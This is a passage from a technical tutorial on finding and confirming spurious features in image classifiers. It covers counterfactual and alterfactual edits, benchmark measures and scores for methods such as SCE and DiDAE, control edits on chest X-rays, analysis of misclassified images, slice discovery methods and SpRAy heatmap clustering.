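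An edit can be convincing without involving a classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) take two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, separate the factors common to both sets from those particular to each, and swap only the latter. They consider it an advantage that the result is less sensitive to a classifier's biases. But this is a drawback for a developer looking for those biases, because the edit would be the same whether the classifier relied on the lungs or on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image.

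A test that Adebayo and colleagues devised for heatmaps would expose this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how the developer replaces the classifier's weights with random ones, or retrains the classifier on shuffled labels, and then recomputes the explanation. If the explanation barely changes, it did not depend on what the classifier had learned. Similarly, if an editing method produces the same white sneaker for a randomised classifier, the whiteness came from the generator. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because an edit can depend on the classifier and still be adversarial.

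The finished picture may also lack the intended change. Bender and colleagues therefore re-encode each DiDAE edit, and count a flip only if the real classifier's prediction changed and the chosen feature moved in the intended direction. They tested this on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, after filtering the training pictures so that water jets predicted the label. For the direction representing water jets, the linear approximation predicted 444 flips, of which 92 passed both checks. For another direction, it predicted 309, of which 4 passed.

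Preferring small edits can hide the feature the classifier relies on most. The grey squares used as a test in the previous sections were designed to reveal this. The correct label depends on the brightness of a small square, but in the training pictures the brightness of the large background usually agrees with it, and the classifier learns to rely on the background. A method that changes as few pixels as possible tends to alter the small square instead, and a developer who sees this sensible edit of the core feature may conclude that the classifier is sound. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) also cautions that enforcing the smallest pixel change may misrepresent a model. On faces, its version of ACE mostly changed skin texture, while a method with looser limits changed the shape of the face, the colour of the teeth and accessories such as glasses.

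### Measuring the faults

In the paper that introduced SCE, Bender and colleagues turned most of these concerns into measures. The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the classifier's decision:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}} .$$

The non-adversarial rate is the share of those flips that also occur in a copy of the classifier. The copy is a distilled model, trained to reproduce the original's outputs starting from different random weights.

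The dominant rate applies when the classifier uses two known features and one has more influence. It is the share of edits that mainly change the dominant feature, divided by the share of pictures with conflicting features in which the classifier follows the dominant one. For example, if a classifier follows the background in 90 per cent of the pictures where background and square disagree, but only 45 per cent of the edits mainly change the background, the dominant rate is 50 per cent.

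The last two measures need an encoder $e$ that describes a picture by features a person can name, such as the 40 attributes that come with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Let $\Delta=e(x)-e(\tilde x)$ be the difference between the original and the edit. Then

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)},\qquad \text{diversity}=1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2).$$

The average leaves out the largest entry. An edit that changes three features by 0.8, 0.2 and 0 has a sparsity of $1-0.1/0.8=0.875$, while one that changes all three by 0.8 has a sparsity of 0. $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ belong to two counterfactuals of the same picture. Diversity is 0 if both counterfactuals change the same features in the same proportions, and 1 if they change entirely different features.

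### The scores

The 2025 benchmark covers six combinations of image set and classifier. In two of them, Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to most of the smiling faces, so they knew which spurious feature the classifier had learned. The tissue samples come from Camelyon17, a collection of slides from several hospitals. In the training subset, every malignant sample comes from one hospital and every benign sample from another. This imitates a real failure that Delzer and Bender describe, in which networks "detected" cancer by recognising a laboratory's staining. Each cell in the table below gives the flip rate, followed by the non-adversarial rate, in per cent.

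| Pictures and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, ResNet-18 | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond faces, ResNet-18 | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smiling faces with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Smiling faces with tag, vision transformer | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
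| Grey squares, ResNet-18 | 3.4 / 100.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
| Tissue samples, ResNet-18 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

Either number can be misleading by itself. On the faces with a tag, DiME flips 88.5 per cent of the ResNet-18's decisions, but only 12.4 per cent of those flips carry over to the copy. On the squares, all of ACE's flips carry over, but it flips only 3.4 per cent of the pictures. Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of all pictures with a flip that carries over. For the ResNet-18 on faces with a tag, that share is 11 per cent for DiME and 94 per cent for SCE.

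The same multiplication makes SCE look less dominant on other tasks. On tissue, SCE flips only 53 per cent of the decisions, so a developer gets no explanation for nearly half the samples. All of its flips carry over, so its product is also 53 per cent, only slightly ahead of FastDiME's 46.5. On smiling faces without a tag, SCE comes last with 75 per cent and ACE comes first with 97. The older methods do well on this easy task and fail mainly when the classifier has learned a spurious feature, which is when a developer most needs the explanation.

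The dominant rate on the squares is 0 per cent for DiME, 7.4 for FastDiME and 36.7 for ACE, compared with 103.9 for SCE. The three older methods reveal that the classifier uses the background much less often than SCE does. On tissue, where staining competes with the signs of a tumour, FastDiME (64.5) and SCE (64.8) score about the same, while DiME scores 2.1 and ACE 12.8.

SCE outperforms the other methods most clearly on diversity. On smiling faces it scores 72.9, while the next best method scores 42.4. On the tagged faces, again with the ResNet-18, SCE falls to 30.9, but none of the others exceeds 1.8, so rerunning them with new random noise gives a developer almost no information about other ways to flip the classifier's prediction. Sparsity on those faces is 72.5 for SCE, 29.3 for ACE and below 8 for DiME and FastDiME.

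In the 2026 benchmark, Bender and colleagues added DiDAE and revised the measures. The first row of the table below gives the share of all pictures with a flip that carries over, counting the more confident of two attempts. "Unbiasedness" replaces the dominant rate, which can exceed 100 per cent when edits favour the dominant feature more often than the classifier does. If $r$ is the dominant rate written as a fraction, unbiasedness is $\exp(-|\ln r|)$, so rates of one half and two both score 50 per cent. The sparsity formula also changed, and scores from the two years are not directly comparable.

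| SCE / DiDAE, in per cent | Grey squares | Blond faces | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a flip that carries over | 92.1 / 81.9 | 96.5 / 58.9 | 43.0 / 58.3 |
| Non-adversarial rate | 93.4 / 84.3 | 96.5 / 82.7 | 78.9 / 61.7 |
| Unbiasedness | 81.5 / 96.5 | 77.9 / 72.3 | 76.4 / 56.8 |
| Sparsity | 84.0 / 75.5 | 29.5 / 61.1 | 16.3 / 31.5 |
| Diversity | 73.3 / 66.1 | 22.8 / 71.8 | 0.0 / 7.9 |

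SCE's flips carry over more often than DiDAE's, but DiDAE's edits of real photographs change fewer features at a time and differ more from one another. The older methods' flips carry over at most 8 per cent of the time on the squares and 25 per cent on the faces. On tissue, however, DiME's flips carry over more often than SCE's, at 49.5 per cent against 43.0.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The same researchers designed SCE and the benchmark, and each measure rewards something SCE was built to do. The locks raise diversity, and restoring regions at every step raises sparsity. The fidelity test is the most problematic, because SCE follows a distilled surrogate of the classifier and the benchmark checks its edits on another distilled copy. A method that finds something distillation smooths away may therefore score lower because its flip is counted as "adversarial".

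The overlap does not explain the whole result, though. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE but kept the surrogate, the non-adversarial rate on the squares fell from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent. So guiding edits with one distilled model is not enough to pass a test on another. The rate should also fall in this case, because without a diffusion model the search can add invisible noise.

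The more serious weakness is that no person looks at the edits. A pattern that fools every network trained on the same data will also fool the copy, and it may fool the encoder behind sparsity and diversity. The 2026 paper makes this point about its own measures and gives SCE as an example. On the sixteen random faces, SCE often flipped the decision by painting masks and textures that do not look like a face. In the earlier paper, Bender and colleagues had presented one such edit as the discovery of a second strategy the classifier used. SCE had outlined the face in black without touching the mouth, and this reduced the smile according to the classifier. It might be a second strategy, but the high non-adversarial rate does not prove that it is.

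DiDAE's scores call for similar caution. On the face images, the encoder used to measure sparsity, diversity and unbiasedness was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary. This favours DiDAE, as its inventors acknowledge. Scores can also vary a lot between runs, and SCE's diversity score on the squares has a standard deviation of 42.4 points over four runs. Its scores on faces and tissue come from a single run.

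Bender and colleagues now give these measures the least weight among their evidence. They give more to unselected random samples, and the most to the "gain", the improvement in a classifier after retraining on the edits. A blinded study in which people judge unfiltered edits has yet to be done. Until then, a developer can use the scores to rule out methods. For example, DiME's non-adversarial rate on the tagged faces is 12 per cent, so most of its flips there provide little information about the classifier. A high score only justifies looking at a random sample of edits.

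### Control edits

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular feature can test this with a control. The developer edits that feature, makes other edits that should not matter, and compares how many predictions each kind of edit changes. If both kinds change the same number, the classifier is merely sensitive to editing in general.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, ran such a comparison on classifiers that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The suspected feature was the X-ray view. In a PA view, the rays pass from back to front through a patient who is usually standing. In an AP view, they pass from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The view can correlate with the diagnosis, but it does not make the diagnosis correct.

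The researchers built ten training sets with increasingly strong correlations between view and effusion, and trained classifiers on each. At the weakest level, 9.9 per cent of the AP pictures and 17.9 per cent of the PA pictures showed an effusion. At the strongest, the figures were 0.6 and 81.0 per cent. A generator changed the view of every test picture. As a control, the researchers flipped the original pictures left to right, shifted or rotated them slightly, and varied their brightness and contrast.

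Editing the view changed 11 per cent of predictions at the weakest level of bias and 47 per cent at the strongest, while the rate for the control edits stayed flat. The increase was nearly steady, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between bias and change rate (it would be 1 if the rate had risen at every step). On unedited pictures, the classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random picture with an effusion above a random one without. A developer who saw an AUC near the bottom of that range would know that something was wrong, but not that the view was the cause.

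This control rules out a general sensitivity to altered pictures, but not faults in the generator, because the control edits never went through the generator. In a separate test of a closely related version of the generator, changing the view left the effusion unchanged in only 72.6 per cent of pictures, according to another classifier. That classifier makes mistakes, but the generator probably added or removed fluid in some pictures, and a prediction that changes as a result may be correct. A better control would send each picture through the generator with the view unchanged, or change an attribute such as age by a similar amount.

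In another part of the study, Xing and colleagues trained further classifiers at the strongest level of bias, adding training pictures whose view had been changed by a different generator. The auditing edits changed only 11.5 per cent of these classifiers' predictions, so side effects of the edits can hardly account for most of the 47 per cent. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because classifiers trained without the added pictures changed 59.3 per cent of their predictions in this second experiment at the same level of bias, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points. The 11 per cent at the weakest level isn't purely a measure of error either, because effusions were still almost twice as common in PA pictures at that level.

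The study also shows how much a score can depend on the network used to evaluate the edits. When the researchers used the generator to add or remove an effusion, the success rate on the same pictures ranged from 32.0 to 47.2 per cent across six public models. The competing generators ranked in nearly the same order under each model, so such scores are more reliable for comparing methods than as absolute figures.

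### Checks for edits that leave the decision unchanged

For an alterfactual, the developer should compare the real classifier's logit differences on the original and edited pictures, as well as the predicted classes. Control edits help to decide how much change to tolerate. For example, with a tolerance of 0.1, even changes to the incidental background of the Two4Two pictures would usually have failed, so a consistent shift over many pictures is a better warning sign.

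The score may also stay the same after a colour edit because the generator changed the boot too little, or because the classifier is so confident about these boots that almost no edit changes its score. The developer can check by using the same generator on the same boots to make an edit that should matter, such as removing the shaft. If that doesn't change the score either, the result of the colour edit is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores colour.

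If an edit changes the separately trained copy's prediction but not the original classifier's, the likely reason is a faint pattern like the one that kept a picture of a terrier classified as a goose.

If an alterfactual changes several features, the developer should first make each change alone on the original picture, to expose effects that cancel each other, like those of the shaft and the heel. The developer should then start from the finished edit and undo each change alone, because some features affect the classifier's output only when other features have particular values.

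The forgery detector from the earlier user study shows why both steps are needed. Suppose an edit turns a 300-word document on light parchment into a 100-word one on dark parchment. The detector classifies both as authentic.

| Document | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Original: 300 words, light | Authentic |
| Only the parchment changed: 300 words, dark | Authentic |
| Only the length changed: 100 words, light | Forged |
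| Finished edit: 100 words, dark | Authentic |

Starting from the original, changing only the parchment has no effect on the verdict, and only the length appears to matter. Starting from the finished edit, restoring the light parchment gives "forged" but restoring the length has no effect, so only the parchment appears to matter. Both steps are therefore needed to detect both features. With six features, the two steps take 12 test pictures, while testing every combination would take 64. However, the two steps can still miss an effect that appears only when three or more features have particular values.

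This search has to use features that a person can name. Looking for cancellation among the activations of the penultimate layer would produce false positives, because cancellation is how a network ignores a feature, as with the background in Two4Two.

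## Using misclassified images to find what the classifier relies on

When a classifier correctly labels a cow on grass, the answer doesn't show whether it used the core feature (the cow), the spurious feature (the grass) or both, because they point to the same class. For a cow on sand, the two features point to different classes, so if the classifier answers "camel", it probably relied on the sand. A developer who doesn't know which spurious features to look for can therefore start with the images the classifier gets wrong.

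### What a list of errors can reveal

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. In 950 of them, cows stand on grass or camels stand on sand. In the other 50, cows stand on sand or camels stand on grass. Suppose also that three classifiers each label 950 photographs correctly. The first uses only the background. The second uses only the animal's shape but makes random mistakes on 5 per cent of the photographs. The third uses both.

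| Classifier | Errors among the 950 usual pictures | Errors among the 50 reversed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0 (0%) | 50 (100%) |
| Shape, with 5% random error | 47.5 (5%) | 2.5 (5%) |
| Both | 30 (3.2%) | 20 (40%) |

All three classifiers score 95 per cent, but their errors differ. All of the background classifier's errors are reversed pictures, compared with one in 20 of the shape classifier's. Two errors picked at random are therefore about 400 times as likely to both be reversed pictures with the background classifier as with the shape classifier. A single misclassified cow on grass rules out a classifier that uses only the background.

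For the classifier that uses both features, counting errors would mislead. Most of its errors are usual pictures, simply because the test set has 19 times as many of those. The error rates reveal the problem: 40 per cent on reversed pictures and 3 per cent on the rest. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) turns this comparison into a definition. An attribute such as the view in an X-ray is an error attribute if, within one class $y$,

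$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}})\gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}}),$$

where $e$ is the error rate on the images with or without the attribute. Staying within one class matters because one class may be harder than another for unrelated reasons.

A higher error rate for camels on grass is only a correlation between grass and errors. Many camels on grass live in zoos, where a fence may hide their legs, and the fence could be causing the errors. Changing the ground in the same photograph, with the fence left in place, would test whether the grass itself causes them.

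Wrong labels can produce the same pattern without any spurious feature. Suppose 2 per cent of the labels are wrong and a classifier identifies every animal perfectly by its shape. It then disagrees with 20 labels, and 19 of these belong to usual pictures, such as a cow on grass with the label "camel". A developer who sorts the pictures by label and background will count this cow as a camel on grass. The reversed group grows to 68 pictures with an error rate of 28 per cent, while the usual group has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, so a perfect classifier seems to rely on the background. The developer can avoid this mistake only by looking at the pictures. Delzer and Bender warn that the attribute labels of CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces used in many of these studies, are inconsistent and partly inaccurate. Errors on ambiguous pictures, such as a distant animal that people can't identify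 either, are also weak evidence about any feature.

### Working through a single error

Once the developer has confirmed that the picture shows a cow on sand and that the classifier labels it "camel", they can edit the image to narrow down the cause of the error.

1. **Make a counterfactual towards the true class.** The target should be "cow", not whichever class is nearest, because the question is what kept the classifier from the right answer. If the edit turns the sand into grass, the background was responsible. If it makes the horns larger, a core feature was too faint.
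2. **Make an alterfactual that keeps the wrong class.** If the coat goes from brown to white and both the answer "camel" and the distance to the boundary stay the same, the coat's colour probably played no part in the error.
3. **Compare with a correctly classified image.** Put a correctly classified cow on sand. If the answer changes to "camel", the first picture was no isolated case. If the answer stays "cow", something else in the first picture, such as the faint horns, must have contributed.

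Counterfactuals for misclassified images should be interpreted differently from those for correctly classified ones. Editing the core features of a correctly classified cow to turn it into a "camel" changes the correct label. When the classifier mislabels a cow, the animal should remain a cow throughout the edit, and only the prediction has to change. A flip to the correct label can therefore mean that the edit removed a misleading feature, strengthened a faint core feature, or is adversarial. The checks in the previous section help identify adversarial edits, but a person has to distinguish between the other two cases.

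Replacing sand with grass also leaves the cause of the error unclear, because it removes the sand and adds grass at the same time. The sand may have counted towards "camel", or the lack of grass may have counted against "cow". Putting the cow on a plain grey background would help to distinguish these explanations, though a grey background is also unusual and may affect the prediction.

The shoe classifier of Mertes and colleagues mislabels a sneaker as "ankle boot" and an ankle boot as "sneaker", so this method can be tried on both images. The paper shows a counterfactual and an alterfactual for each, next to those for a boot and a sneaker that the classifier labels correctly. The counterfactuals change the shaft, and the alterfactuals change the colour or the shaft's width.

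For the misclassified sneaker, the counterfactual moves towards "sneaker". If it removes height around the ankle, the classifier was probably responding to a high collar as it would to a shaft. For the misclassified boot, the counterfactual moves towards "ankle boot". If it adds height, the boot's shaft was too low or too faint. The alterfactuals suggest that colour did not cause either error. Removing the shaft also changes the answer for a correctly classified boot. The same core feature would then account for both the right and the wrong answers, which suggests that the errors come from borderline shoes rather than a spurious feature.

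That conclusion may not hold for the classifier's other errors. Mertes and colleagues chose the misclassified shoes at random for a study in which people predicted the classifier's answers, but they accepted only shoes for which both edits worked. About one counterfactual in eight fails to change the class, and the shoes excluded as a result may include some that were misclassified for less obvious reasons.

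Alterfactuals of misclassified images can also fail in a way that those of correctly classified images do not. The discriminator learns what each class looks like from the classifier's predictions rather than the true labels, so for a sneaker classified as an "ankle boot", it pushes the generator towards a realistic ankle boot. If the edited image does show a boot, the unchanged prediction is now correct, and the edit no longer helps explain why the classifier mislabelled the sneaker.

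### Explaining errors with named concepts

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) proposed a method that is faster than generating and inspecting two edits for every error. It edits the classifier's activations and produces a list of words instead of a picture. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on an ordinary processor and does not need the training data.

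The developer first assembles a bank of concepts, such as "snow", "stripes" or "blurriness", with about 100 pictures that show each concept and 100 that do not. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their penultimate activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. Abid and colleagues started with 170 concepts and dropped two whose linear classifiers were less than 70 per cent accurate.

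Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the misclassified image, $y$ its true class and $\tilde c_i$ the direction of concept $i$, scaled so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept in the example pictures. The method looks for the amounts $w_i$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\; L\Big(y;\ \phi(x)+\sum_i w_i\tilde c_i\Big)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1+\beta\lVert w\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i^{\min}\le w_i\le w_i^{\max}.$$

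The loss $L$ is low when the rest of the network classifies the edited activations as the true class. The $\alpha$ term pushes most of the amounts $w_i$ to zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts. A large positive $w_i$ means adding the concept would help correct the error, and a large negative one means removing it would.

The limits on $w_i$ prevent the method from adding a concept that is already in the picture or removing one that is absent. Abid and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose training set had 50 pictures of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with a bed. When it misclassified a dog in water, a simpler version of the method, which tried each concept separately, suggested adding both a bed and water. The limits lowered the score for water.

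To test the method, the researchers trained 20 classifiers on pictures of five animals, planting one spurious feature in each classifier's training pictures. For one classifier, every dog in the training pictures appeared with snow. That classifier was right on 76 per cent of the pictures with snow but only 12 per cent of those without. For each classifier, the researchers took 50 misclassified pictures that lacked the planted feature and checked whether the method ranked that feature among its top three concepts. It did so in 95 per cent of cases on average, and in every case for dogs and snow. The lowest rate was 70 per cent, for dogs and grass.

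Control classifiers with no planted feature make these results more convincing, but they also reveal a weakness. In 17 of the 20 cases, the method never ranked the concept in the top three for the control. But it listed water for 66 per cent of the control's errors on birds and horses for half of its errors on dogs. A concept can therefore rank high even if nobody tied it to the class in the training pictures. The control started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the association. A developer can use such a control to measure how often a concept appears without being planted.

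The method can suggest only concepts that are in the bank. When Abid and colleagues removed "snow" from the bank, the top suggestions for the misclassified dogs were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". "Mountain" is a useful hint, but a developer who did not already suspect snow might not infer it from the list. Concept directions can also resemble one another by accident. On skin photographs, the method sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because those directions were close to that of some skin texture missing from the bank.

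The medical tests show that an error can have a clear cause without involving a spurious feature. A classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) was trained only on frontal X-rays. In all 150 misclassified side views that the researchers examined, the concept "lateral view" received the largest negative score. The side view is a plausible cause of these errors, but the classifier failed because its training data contained no such images, not because it had learned to link them with a diagnosis.

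For a skin disease classifier, the method ranked dark skin among the three most harmful concepts in 23 of 24 errors on dark-skinned patients with allergic contact dermatitis. This explanation is plausible because the training images of the condition included 259 of the lightest skin tones and only 24 of the darkest. But the classifier distinguished 114 conditions with an overall accuracy of 20 per cent, so it would have made many errors on any skin tone. To establish that dark skin matters, a developer would also have to compare the error rates on light and dark skin.

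### Errors as stand-ins for the minority group

In the cow and camel example, the reversed pictures are the minority group, the few images in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. Finding them normally requires someone to record the background of every picture. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a classifier's errors on its own training pictures instead. They trained a network in the usual way, collected the pictures it got wrong, and trained a second network in which each of those pictures counted several times. If $E$ is the set of errors, the second network minimises

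$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one picture and $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

The first network's training has to stop early, because a large network eventually memorises its training pictures, including the minority group, and then makes no errors to collect. On the waterbirds and landbirds described earlier, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, while stopping much earlier or later gave less informative errors.

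Waterbirds on land made up 1.2 per cent of the training pictures but 19.1 per cent of the errors. The classifier misclassified 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land. The table compares all four groups, and its accuracies are those of a normally trained network on test pictures.

| Group | Accuracy | How over-represented among the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 72.6% | 15.92 times |
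| Landbirds on water | 73.3% | 6.97 times |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.3% | 2.40 times |
| Landbirds on land | 99.3% | 0.02 times |

Waterbirds on water are over-represented among the errors even though their background agrees with their label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network favours "landbird" because only 23 per cent of the training pictures show waterbirds. Waterbirds on water make up almost 22 per cent of the training pictures, so over-representation by a factor of 2.40 makes them about half of all the errors. A developer who looked through these errors would mostly see waterbirds on water, and might miss the role of the background, which, as with the cows and camels, is visible in the error rates rather than the counts.

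Such a mixed set of errors works well as training material. The second network's accuracy on its worst group was 86.7 per cent, up from 72.6, while its average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.3. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points, so the specific images hardly mattered. Leaving out the waterbirds on water lowered it by 6 points, so even the errors where the background matched the bird were useful.

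The method still requires someone to know what the groups are. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, where they knew each bird's background. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5 per cent. The labelled set can be small, since 119 pictures were enough for the birds, but someone must already suspect that the background matters to label pictures by it.

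### Sorting errors into groups

A developer without such a suspicion needs a method that finds the groups as well. Researchers call this problem slice discovery, where a slice is a group of images that share some property and that the classifier often gets wrong. *HiBug2* (2025) divides existing methods into those that cluster the images and then look for a description of each cluster, and those that describe every image with a list of attributes and then search for combinations of attributes with many errors.

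Domino, a widely used method that clusters first, groups images in CLIP's shared picture-and-text space so that each group has similar contents and similar mistakes, then retrieves a phrase close to the group. LADDER, which *CASPER* (2026) describes, translates the classifier's internal representation into such a space. For each class, it subtracts the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones and retrieves sentences that match the difference. If most misclassified waterbirds are on land, the difference should contain something like "water". But if half the errors come from the background and half from poor lighting, averaging may mix the two causes.

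Describing the images first gives clearer groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 40 yes-or-no attributes of CelebA form 780 pairs with four combinations each, or 3,120 groups to check. Some of these will have a high error rate by chance. To guard against this, *GH-ESD* (2025) treats each group as a hypothesis and tests it statistically, for systems that locate or outline individual objects. A developer can do the same for a classifier by searching for groups in one set of images and measuring their error rates in another.

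In most of these methods, a second model supplies the descriptions, which may not reflect what the classifier relies on. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake in the background", and then compute the class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified images, finds the concepts whose values most affect the predicted class, and clusters the images by the network's scores for those concepts. It also favours clusters whose images share both true and predicted concept values.

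CB-SLICE distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, the network gets a concept wrong. On a task that asks for the sum of two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found a group in which the network read a 3 on the right as a 2, confusing similar shapes rather than relying on a spurious feature. In the second, the network gets every important concept right but gives the wrong answer, usually because the combination was rare in training. In the same task, the researchers had coloured 90 per cent of the "1, 1" pairs red. When a pair was not red, the network recognised both digits but still gave the wrong sum.

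CB-SLICE also explained the bird errors more fully. The network classified about 80 per cent of the landbirds on water correctly, so the water alone can't explain the errors on the rest. In one group of errors, the network had wrongly predicted "medium size" for landbirds. About 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, and medium-sized birds in front of a lake are almost all waterbirds. The wrong size and the water together led the network to classify these landbirds as waterbirds. A developer who knew only that the errors were on landbirds on water would have missed the role of size.

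Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with older methods on data with known error groups. The older methods include GEORGE, which clusters the internal representations within each class, and Spotlight, which looks for dense regions where the loss is high. For each known group, the researchers took the best-matching cluster. The first number in each cell is the percentage of the cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the known group, and the second is the percentage of the whole cluster that does.

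| Method | Waterbirds and landbirds | Men and women | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 62 / 24 | 64 / 53 | 86 / 40 |
| GEORGE | 18 / 8 | 41 / 15 | 84 / 72 |
| HiBug2 | 25 / 25 | 40 / 39 | 50 / 44 |
| Spotlight | 0 / 4 | 10 / 9 | 13 / 11 |
| CB-SLICE | 83 / 76 | 84 / 66 | 91 / 86 |

CB-SLICE leads in every comparison, but part of its lead may come from clustering only errors. Minority groups are much more common among the errors than in the full data, so even a small random sample of errors would contain many images from them. Giving every method only the errors would show how much the concepts add. Computing the scores also requires knowing the right groups in advance. A developer looking at 15 clusters doesn't know these groups, and some clusters are noise. Konforti and colleagues therefore rank the clusters by how similar their members are and how consistently the network gives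 them the same wrong answer.

Like conceptual counterfactuals, CB-SLICE can identify only the concepts on its list. The researchers had included the background in the list for the bird images. CB-SLICE also requires a concept bottleneck model, so a developer with an ordinary classifier would have to train a second network, which might make different mistakes from the first.

### When there are few errors, or none

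All of these methods fail if the spurious feature and the label agree in every test image. Without the 50 reversed pictures, the background classifier would score 100 per cent on the cow and camel test. The mistake that ImageNet classifiers make with bird feeders and hummingbirds could go unnoticed for the same reason.

The problem is almost as bad when the minority group is tiny. Delzer and Bender trained nine classifiers on small sets of images, most of them with 800 for training and 200 for validation. Seven of the nine classified every training image correctly, so they left no training errors to examine. In the sets with the strongest correlation, only four of the validation images came from the minority groups.

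As few as four misclassified images can be enough to reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious feature. In synthetic pictures of a small red square, the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. The classifier scored 97.5 per cent on the validation images, which means it made five errors. The accuracies that Delzer and Bender report for the separate groups imply that four of the five were the minority images. A developer who looked at those five pictures could have spotted the reliance on the background, even though the overall score was high. The same classifier scored 51.1 per cent on a test set with equal groups. The classifier for the tissue samples made only two validation errors, both in the same minority group, and got the other two minority images right. Two errors could easily be chance, but this classifier scored only 55.3 per cent when the groups were equal.

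Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, does not need errors. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed it to search for spurious features in a whole dataset by grouping the explanations of right and wrong answers alike. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, usually shrinks the heatmaps, and measures how similar each pair is. One common measure for heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

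where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarities define a network of links between images, and an algorithm called spectral clustering divides it into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. A person then looks at a few heatmaps from each group to work out what its members have in common.

SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier on horse images. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, and two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy also uncovered a fault in the neural network that had seemed sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to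 use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could find minority groups of only ten images in 1,000. It was nearly perfect on the red squares. On faces with a watermark that was usually bolder when the person smiled, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces it assigned to the minority group belonged there. The researchers obtained no usable groups for the classifier of blond hair, whose spurious feature was the person's sex. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers mostly drew the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional map of the images. They also had to try many settings, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious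 feature would have found the same groups.

SpRAy found only six of the ten minority images, in a group of 30. That is a precision of 20 per cent, about the same as the 19.1 per cent that Liu and colleagues achieved with training errors. The group is too impure to serve as a set of labels, but it may still be useful, because a person looking through the 30 images might notice six that differ from the rest in the same way.

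In some of its apparent failures, SpRAy may have found spurious features that Delzer and Bender had not planted. It grouped some tissue samples by a black bar across the image, which appeared only in samples without cancer, and many of the faces by background colour, which was probably correlated with hair colour in their small selection of faces. Accidental correlations like these are common with so few images. A group of similar heatmaps is therefore a reason to edit the feature they highlight, even if the developer was looking for a different one.

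## Confirming a suspected spurious feature and removing it

A group of similar errors or heatmaps can lead a developer to suspect that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, such as the bird feeder in pictures of hummingbirds. Two tests can confirm the suspicion. The first is to show the classifier the feature without the object and see whether it still gives the object's class, as happened when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the copyright tag onto a sports car. The second is to leave the object in the picture, change only the feature, and see whether the decision changes. The two tests can give different results. If either a feeder or a hummingbird is enough for the classifier to answer "hummingbird", it will give that answer for an empty feeder, but removing the feeder from behind a real hummingbird will not change the answer.

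### A search through all of ImageNet

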